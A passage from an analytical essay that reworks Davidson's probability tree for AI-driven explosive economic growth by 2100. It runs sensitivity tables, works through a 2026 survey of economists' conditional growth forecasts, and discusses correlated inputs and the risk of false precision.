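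Raising the status-quo forecast's probability of explosive growth from zero to 1% has little effect, increasing the weight needed to bring 28% below 10% from 64% to 67%. The method of averaging matters far more. With equal weights, the plain average of 28% and 0.1% is 14%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 2%. If the status-quo figure is one in a million, the plain average stays at 14% while the geometric result falls to 0.06%. The geometric mean is a poor choice for this comparison because the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million comes from the tail of a fitted curve, and the experts gave no information about that tail.

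A larger problem is that the tree already includes ordinary growth. In the 2021 version, steady or slow growth has a 65% probability. A forecaster who gives half the weight to a status-quo forecast raises that to about 82%. If they do this because AI might arrive late or run into bottlenecks, they count those doubts twice, since the tree already includes them.

An outside weight makes more sense as a precaution against errors in the tree as a whole. Davidson might have framed the problem badly or trusted arguments that sound better than they are. This concern is stronger for the updated version, where 95% confidence in timely AI lowers the share of steady or slow growth to 28%. That result departs greatly from a long record and rests on one person's structure and a few rough inputs.

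Readers can check whether an outside weight is reasonable by translating it into a judgement about AI. A weight of 64% against the 2021 figure has almost the same effect as lowering the probability that explosive growth follows human-level AI from 60% to 21%. A weight of 82% against the updated figure is like lowering that probability to about 10.5%, near the bottom of Clancy's range of 10–20%. A sceptic who finds these conditional probabilities too low should use a smaller outside weight.

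### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Christensen and colleagues did not ask their experts to assume advanced AI, so the answers do not distinguish doubts about AI from doubts about its effect on growth. The more recent survey mentioned at the start, which Open Philanthropy funded, does distinguish them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results.

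The researchers collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. They contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished, and some of those did not meet the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited. Adjusting the results for experience and location made little difference.

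Respondents forecast average US growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, first without any assumption about AI and then for three scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. AI researchers compress years of work into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, and regulation or slow adoption might delay its use.

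| Group | Median growth, 2045–2049 | Median assuming rapid AI progress | 90th percentile assuming rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Assuming rapid progress raised expected growth in every group, by one percentage point among economists and by more than two among AI experts. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy double in 20 years instead of 28, but this is still far below explosive growth. Economists expected old technologies, habits and institutions to slow the spread of new technologies, as happened with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

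The survey asked respondents for their 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, not for the probability of growth above 15% or 30%. The researchers again fitted normal curves to each person's answers. They also capped the combined distributions at 10% growth, although some experts had forecast growth well above that. For AI experts, the combined 90th percentile reached the cap. The published results therefore show only that some respondents took very fast growth seriously. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the historical data shown in the survey may have kept forecasts too close to past rates.

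In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the total variation, while disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Davidson and Besiroglu, by contrast, differ mainly about when AI will arrive. The economists' two kinds of disagreement can't be separated perfectly, because two economists who assumed "rapid" progress may have had different AI abilities in mind.

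Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The survey closed months before the evidence appeared that led the AI Futures Project to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so this estimate may be out of date. Forecasts that assume rapid progress are less likely to be outdated for this reason. A separate expert panel that answered similar questions in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were little different.

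These conditional forecasts are directly relevant to Davidson's estimate of a 60% chance that explosive growth follows human-level AI. The median economist gave at most a 10% chance that US growth would exceed 7% in 2045–2049, even after rapid AI progress. The chance of 30% growth in those years must be even lower. If 10% replaced Davidson's 60%, his tree would give 6% with the 2021 timing and 10% with the 2026 timing. Using the average of 10% and 60% instead would give 17% and 33%.

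Growth could also become explosive before 2045 or after 2049, so the probability for the whole century could exceed 10%. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, whereas Davidson imagines robots that can replace every worker. In models with weak links, explosive growth can depend on automating the last few tasks, so an economist could without contradiction forecast 3.5% growth for this scenario and much faster growth under full automation. No one has asked a large group of economists for the probability of 30% growth if machines can do every job.

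## How far the probability moves when several weights change together

People who disagree with Davidson about when AI will arrive often disagree with him about its effects too. His probability tree can serve as a calculator for such combinations of beliefs. With the same symbols as before, the formula is:

P = a × t × b + (1 − a) × u

Here, *a* stands for a virtual worker by 2080, *t* for its tendency to drive explosive growth, *b* for the absence of obstacles, and *u* for explosive growth without such AI. The results below are recalculations. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Epoch AI published them or chose these ranges or combinations of inputs.

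### One input at a time

The next table starts from Davidson's 2021 values of 45%, 80%, 75% and 2%. It moves each input between a low and a high value while the other three stay fixed.

| Input | Low value | High value | Explosive growth by 2100 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in time (a) | 15%, Davidson's semi-informative priors | 70%, Cotra's best guess | 11–43% | 32 points |
| Tendency to drive explosive growth (t) | 44%, Davidson's method with no weight on idea-based theories | 90%, Davidson's figure before he allowed for the models failing | 16–31% | 15 points |
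| No obstacle (b) | 50%, the limit in Davidson's main text | 90%, the favourable end of "unlikely" on Erdil and Besiroglu's scale | 19–34% | 14 points |
| Explosive growth without such AI (u) | 0%, the survey by Christensen and colleagues, rounded down | 10%, the most Davidson considers reasonable | 27–33% | 6 points |

The widths come from unrounded results. The 44% comes from setting the weight on idea-based theories to zero in the earlier formula for Davidson's theory weights.

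With the 2021 sources, AI timing had about twice as much influence as either of the next two inputs. Explosive growth without AI (u) came last only because Davidson does not apply the long-run curve to that case. If his growth multiplier model were used there, u would be the second most influential input.

The ranges for t and b are fairly narrow because they come from people who take explosive growth seriously. Sceptics such as Matt Clancy give much lower probabilities, but usually as a single figure that covers both inputs.

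### Timing against everything that follows

Multiplying t by b gives the probability that explosive growth follows if the AI arrives in time. The next table varies this conditional probability and AI timing together and keeps u at 2%.

| Virtual worker by 2080 | 10% follows | 20% follows | 50% follows | 60% follows | 75% follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 5% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 45% | 6% | 10% | 24% | 28% | 35% |
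| 72% | 8% | 15% | 37% | 44% | 55% |
| 95% | 10% | 19% | 48% | 57% | 71% |

The columns use 10% (the bottom of Clancy's range), 20% (Erdil and Besiroglu's minimum), 50% (the midpoint of their "about as likely as not"), 60% (the tree's value) and 75% (the value Davidson would have chosen directly). The rows use Davidson's priors, his 2021 figure, Erdil's spring 2025 forecast with a constant yearly chance, and the 95% reading of late-2026 forecasts.

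Each belief limits the effect of the other. For someone who gives explosive growth a 10% chance of following AI's arrival, even the most dramatic news about AI timing raises their overall probability of it by seven points, from 3% to 10%. For someone who gives it a 75% chance, the same news raises the overall probability by 58 points.

Changing both beliefs together also moves the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. From Davidson's 2021 position, raising the timing forecast to 95% adds 29 percentage points, and raising the conditional probability to 75% adds almost 7. Doing both adds 43, which is 7.5 points more than the sum. The extra 7.5 points are the product of the two changes, 0.50 × 0.15.

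### Three consistent sets of beliefs

**A sceptical economist.** The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. In that scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, which makes it similar to Davidson's virtual worker. If each later five-year period had the same 14% chance, the probability of reaching that scenario by 2080 would be about 81%. Karger and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047. A constant yearly chance with that median gives a similar figure for 2080, so 80% is a reasonable input even for a sceptic.

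This economist puts no weight on idea-based theories, which makes t 44%. For obstacles, the economist uses the 27% that came from treating Epoch AI's nine objections as independent. Independence suits the explanations economists gave in the survey, which listed many separate frictions. Besides slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips, they mentioned climate change, falling immigration and, under rapid progress, social unrest and large numbers of people leaving work. With a 1% chance of explosive growth without AI, the result is:

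P = 0.80 × 0.44 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.095 + 0.002 = 9.7%

The implied conditional probability of 12% may still be too high. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions under rapid progress, the 90th percentile for US growth in 2045–2049 was 8.4%. A conditional probability of 5% would give a result of about 4%.

**Davidson in 2021.** The inputs are those of the original tree, which give 28%.

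**Late-2026 timing with Epoch AI's conditional estimate.** Someone who accepts the recent forecasts of AI progress might use 95% for timing. With 50%, the middle of Erdil and Besiroglu's range for what follows, the result is:

P = 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.475 + 0.001 = 48%

The ends of their range, 33% and 66%, give probabilities of 31% and 63%. Their estimate covers theory and obstacles together, so the table below assumes t stays at Davidson's 80%, which makes b 62.5%.

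| | Sceptical economist | Davidson, 2021 | Late-2026 timing, Epoch AI's conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in time (a) | 80% | 45% | 95% |
| Tendency (t) | 44% | 80% | 80% |
| No obstacle (b) | 27% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Without such AI (u) | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| **Explosive growth by 2100** | **10%** | **28%** | **48%** |
| No explosive growth: AI is late | 20% | 54% | 5% |
| No explosive growth: AI has no such tendency | 45% | 9% | 19% |
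| No explosive growth: an obstacle stops it | 26% | 9% | 29% |

The last three rows break down each forecaster's probability of no explosive growth by reason. Late AI accounted for three quarters of that probability for Davidson in 2021, but it accounts for only about a tenth for someone with late-2026 timing.

The economist's result is 10%, which is 38 points below the one with late-2026 timing. Different forecasts of whether AI will arrive in time explain hardly any of the gap. Raising the economist's chance of timely AI to 95% would increase the result to only 11% if nothing else changed. It would rise to 40% if the economist kept the original chance of timely AI but used Epoch AI's conditional estimate.

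Researchers disagree about whether this pattern is typical. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion in a 2025 essay that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", but their own survey found the opposite among economists. Cunningham's conclusion fits Davidson and Besiroglu, while the survey result fits a sceptical economist who can accept almost any AI forecast and still expect ordinary growth.

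### How the ranking has changed since 2021

When the one-at-a-time exercise is repeated with a timing forecast of 95%, AI timing drops from first place to third, behind the tendency and the absence of obstacles. The ranges for t, b and u stay the same, but the range for timing is now 72–99%. The low end is Erdil's spring 2025 forecast, the most sceptical recent forecast that gives a date for AI that can do any remote job. The high end is an extrapolation from Lifland and colleagues' most confident figure, a 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If it doesn't exist by then, a 6.5% chance of it arriving in each later year would bring the total to 99% by 2080.

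| Input | Slope in 2021 | Slope in late 2026 | Results in 2021 | Results in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in time (a) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 11–43% | 44–59% |
| Tendency (t) | 0.34 | 0.71 | 16–31% | 32–64% |
| No obstacle (b) | 0.36 | 0.76 | 19–34% | 38–69% |
| Without such AI (u) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 27–33% | 57–58% |

The slope for timing has not changed, because it depends only on what happens with and without the AI. Timing matters less now because a smaller range of timing forecasts remains in dispute. The slopes for t and b have roughly doubled because the AI is now roughly twice as likely to arrive, and those inputs matter only if it does. If the other inputs keep Davidson's values, the slope for obstacles exceeds the slope for timing once the timing forecast passes 73%, and the slope for the tendency exceeds it once the forecast passes 77%.

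Disputes about the exact date of advanced AI can therefore have little effect on a forecast for 2100. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only simulations that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research. They got mid-2028 when they extended the trend in AI staff's reports of how much AI helps them. Other extrapolations and a simple model by Davidson gave dates between these two. The methods are not independent, since most start from recent evidence of faster progress at one company, Anthropic. But even if all of them were 20 years too early, the AI would still arrive three decades before the tree's deadline.

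Mowshowitz warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can produce very different dates, and advises people to prepare for slower progress as well. This sensitivity is a much stronger reason to doubt a forecast for 2027 than one for 2080.

As a result, evidence about AI's economic effects has become more valuable. Raising b from 60% to 80% would have added 7 percentage points to the probability in 2021, and now adds 15. Erdil and Besiroglu end their paper with questions whose answers would change their views, and most concern this part of the forecast. They ask whether robots will cost more or less than the computation that runs them, whether early AI will be so unreliable that companies lose money using it, and whether resistance to a technology weakens as its value rises. They think a detailed study of the economics of robotics could plausibly answer the first question.

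### When the inputs share a cause

With the 2021 ranges, the probability is 3% when every input is set to its low value and 60% when every input is set to its high value. With the late-2026 ranges, it is 16% and 80%. Such extreme combinations would be unlikely if the inputs were unrelated, but they become much more plausible if one underlying fact pushes all the inputs in the same direction.

The most likely candidate is AI's general ability to solve problems, which already links the obstacles to one another and could also affect the tree's first input. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI were less useful than growth models imply, companies would have less reason to invest in it. Lower investment would slow automation and delay human-level AI.

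An invented example shows the effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be powerful or weak in this sense.

| | AI is powerful | AI is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker by 2080 | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Explosive growth follows | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Explosive growth by 2100 | 57% | 10% | 33% |

The averages of the first two rows match Davidson's inputs. Varying only the timing estimate from 20% to 70% gives a probability of explosive growth of 14–43%, and varying only the conditional probability from 40% to 80% gives 19–37%. Varying both gives 10–57%, close to the 15–60% range Davidson gave for his own changes of mind.

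The average also rises from 28% to 33%. If a virtual worker arrives, it has probably arrived in the world where AI is powerful, so its arrival is evidence that explosive growth will follow. The correct conditional probability here is 71%, not 60%. The tree allows for this if a forecaster first imagines that the AI has arrived and then estimates what would follow. A forecaster who considers the obstacles without first imagining the arrival will tend to choose too low a number. This might help explain why Davidson's direct guess was 75% while his separate steps gave 60%, though he doesn't suggest this.

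With timing near 95%, the AI's arrival is no longer strong evidence, because it would probably arrive in either world. The link between t and b still matters, because an AI that is good at solving problems is more likely both to behave as growth models assume and to find ways around shortages.

Early arrival could also make some obstacles worse. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time of their paper could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware would be more than 100 times cheaper in 2045 than in 2027, so AI that arrived in 2027 would start with far fewer simulated workers, and each would be more expensive to run. Over a few years, this shortage could outweigh the advantages of powerful AI. By 2100 it should matter little, since investors would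 have had decades to build more chips.

### Which claims survive

The same three sets of beliefs also give probabilities for the tree's other outcomes. The table leaves Davidson's remaining assumptions unchanged.

| Outcome | Sceptical economist | Davidson, 2021 | Late-2026 timing, Epoch AI's conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Significant increase | 21% | 7% | 23% |
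| Steady growth | 32% | 24% | 14% |
| Slow growth | 38% | 40% | 16% |

The probability of explosive growth stays above 1% in every combination here, even with all the inputs at their 2021 lows. To go below 1%, the sceptical economist would have to think explosive growth had less than about a 1% chance of happening even after human-level AI had arrived.

The claim that the probability is at least 10% is slightly less robust. It holds for anyone who gives timely AI at least a 45% chance and accepts Erdil and Besiroglu's minimum of 20% for explosive growth given such AI. The sceptical economist's probability is just under 10% and could be much lower without contradiction.

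Whether explosive growth is more likely than not depends on a few percentage points. With a timing forecast of 95%, the conditional probability has to exceed about 53% for the overall probability to exceed 50%. The tree's 60% exceeds that threshold, but the midpoint of Epoch AI's range does not. Near-certainty has much less support, because even the most favourable late-2026 values give an overall probability of only 80%.

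Davidson considered it robust that explosive, steady and slow growth each deserve a probability above 10%. That still holds under the new AI forecasts, because even if a virtual worker were certain to arrive by 2080, his other inputs would leave steady and slow growth with 12% each. However, his ranking of the outcomes changes from 2021, when slow growth was the most likely. With the late-2026 timing forecasts, slow growth is far less likely than explosive growth unless the forecaster also doubts AI's effect on the economy.

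One further claim holds throughout: confidence that advanced AI will arrive is not enough to justify confidence in explosive growth.

### False precision

Multiplying rough guesses can make them look like measurements. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls both Davidson's and Epoch AI's reports useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Its main objection is that the growth models behind t can depend on one exact value, as Frankel's does. It also argues that economists have no good reason to think returns measured today would hold in a radically different economy. On this view, we don't know enough to justify choosing 80% for t.

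Davidson acknowledges that his process is a pragmatic guide full of difficult judgement calls and that others may not find it useful, and he rounds his results "to avoid any pretence at precision". His caution is justified. With late-2026 timing, lowering both t and b by ten points reduces the result from 57% to 43%, and raising both by the same amount increases it to 73%. Nobody can estimate either input to within ten points, so the second digit of 57% means very little.

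But a forecaster who refuses to give numbers still has to make the same judgements, and nobody else can check them. The essay's author expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, which corresponds to a low t in the tree. With late-2026 timing and Davidson's figure for obstacles, a t of 20% gives a 14% probability of explosive growth, and a t of 5% gives 4%. Readers can see how much the criticism would change the forecast and decide whether it justifies so large a change. Without the calculation, the author and Davidson might argue about AI timing, which would hardly affect the result for someone with such a low t.

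This defence works better for the inputs than for the structure. Readers can replace any of the four numbers, but they can't tell from the formula whether a question is missing. The formula has no separate input for the step from virtual workers to robots, or for Clancy's suggestion that many moderate obstacles could together hold growth to 15%. Readers who share those doubts have to lower b and decide for themselves by how much.
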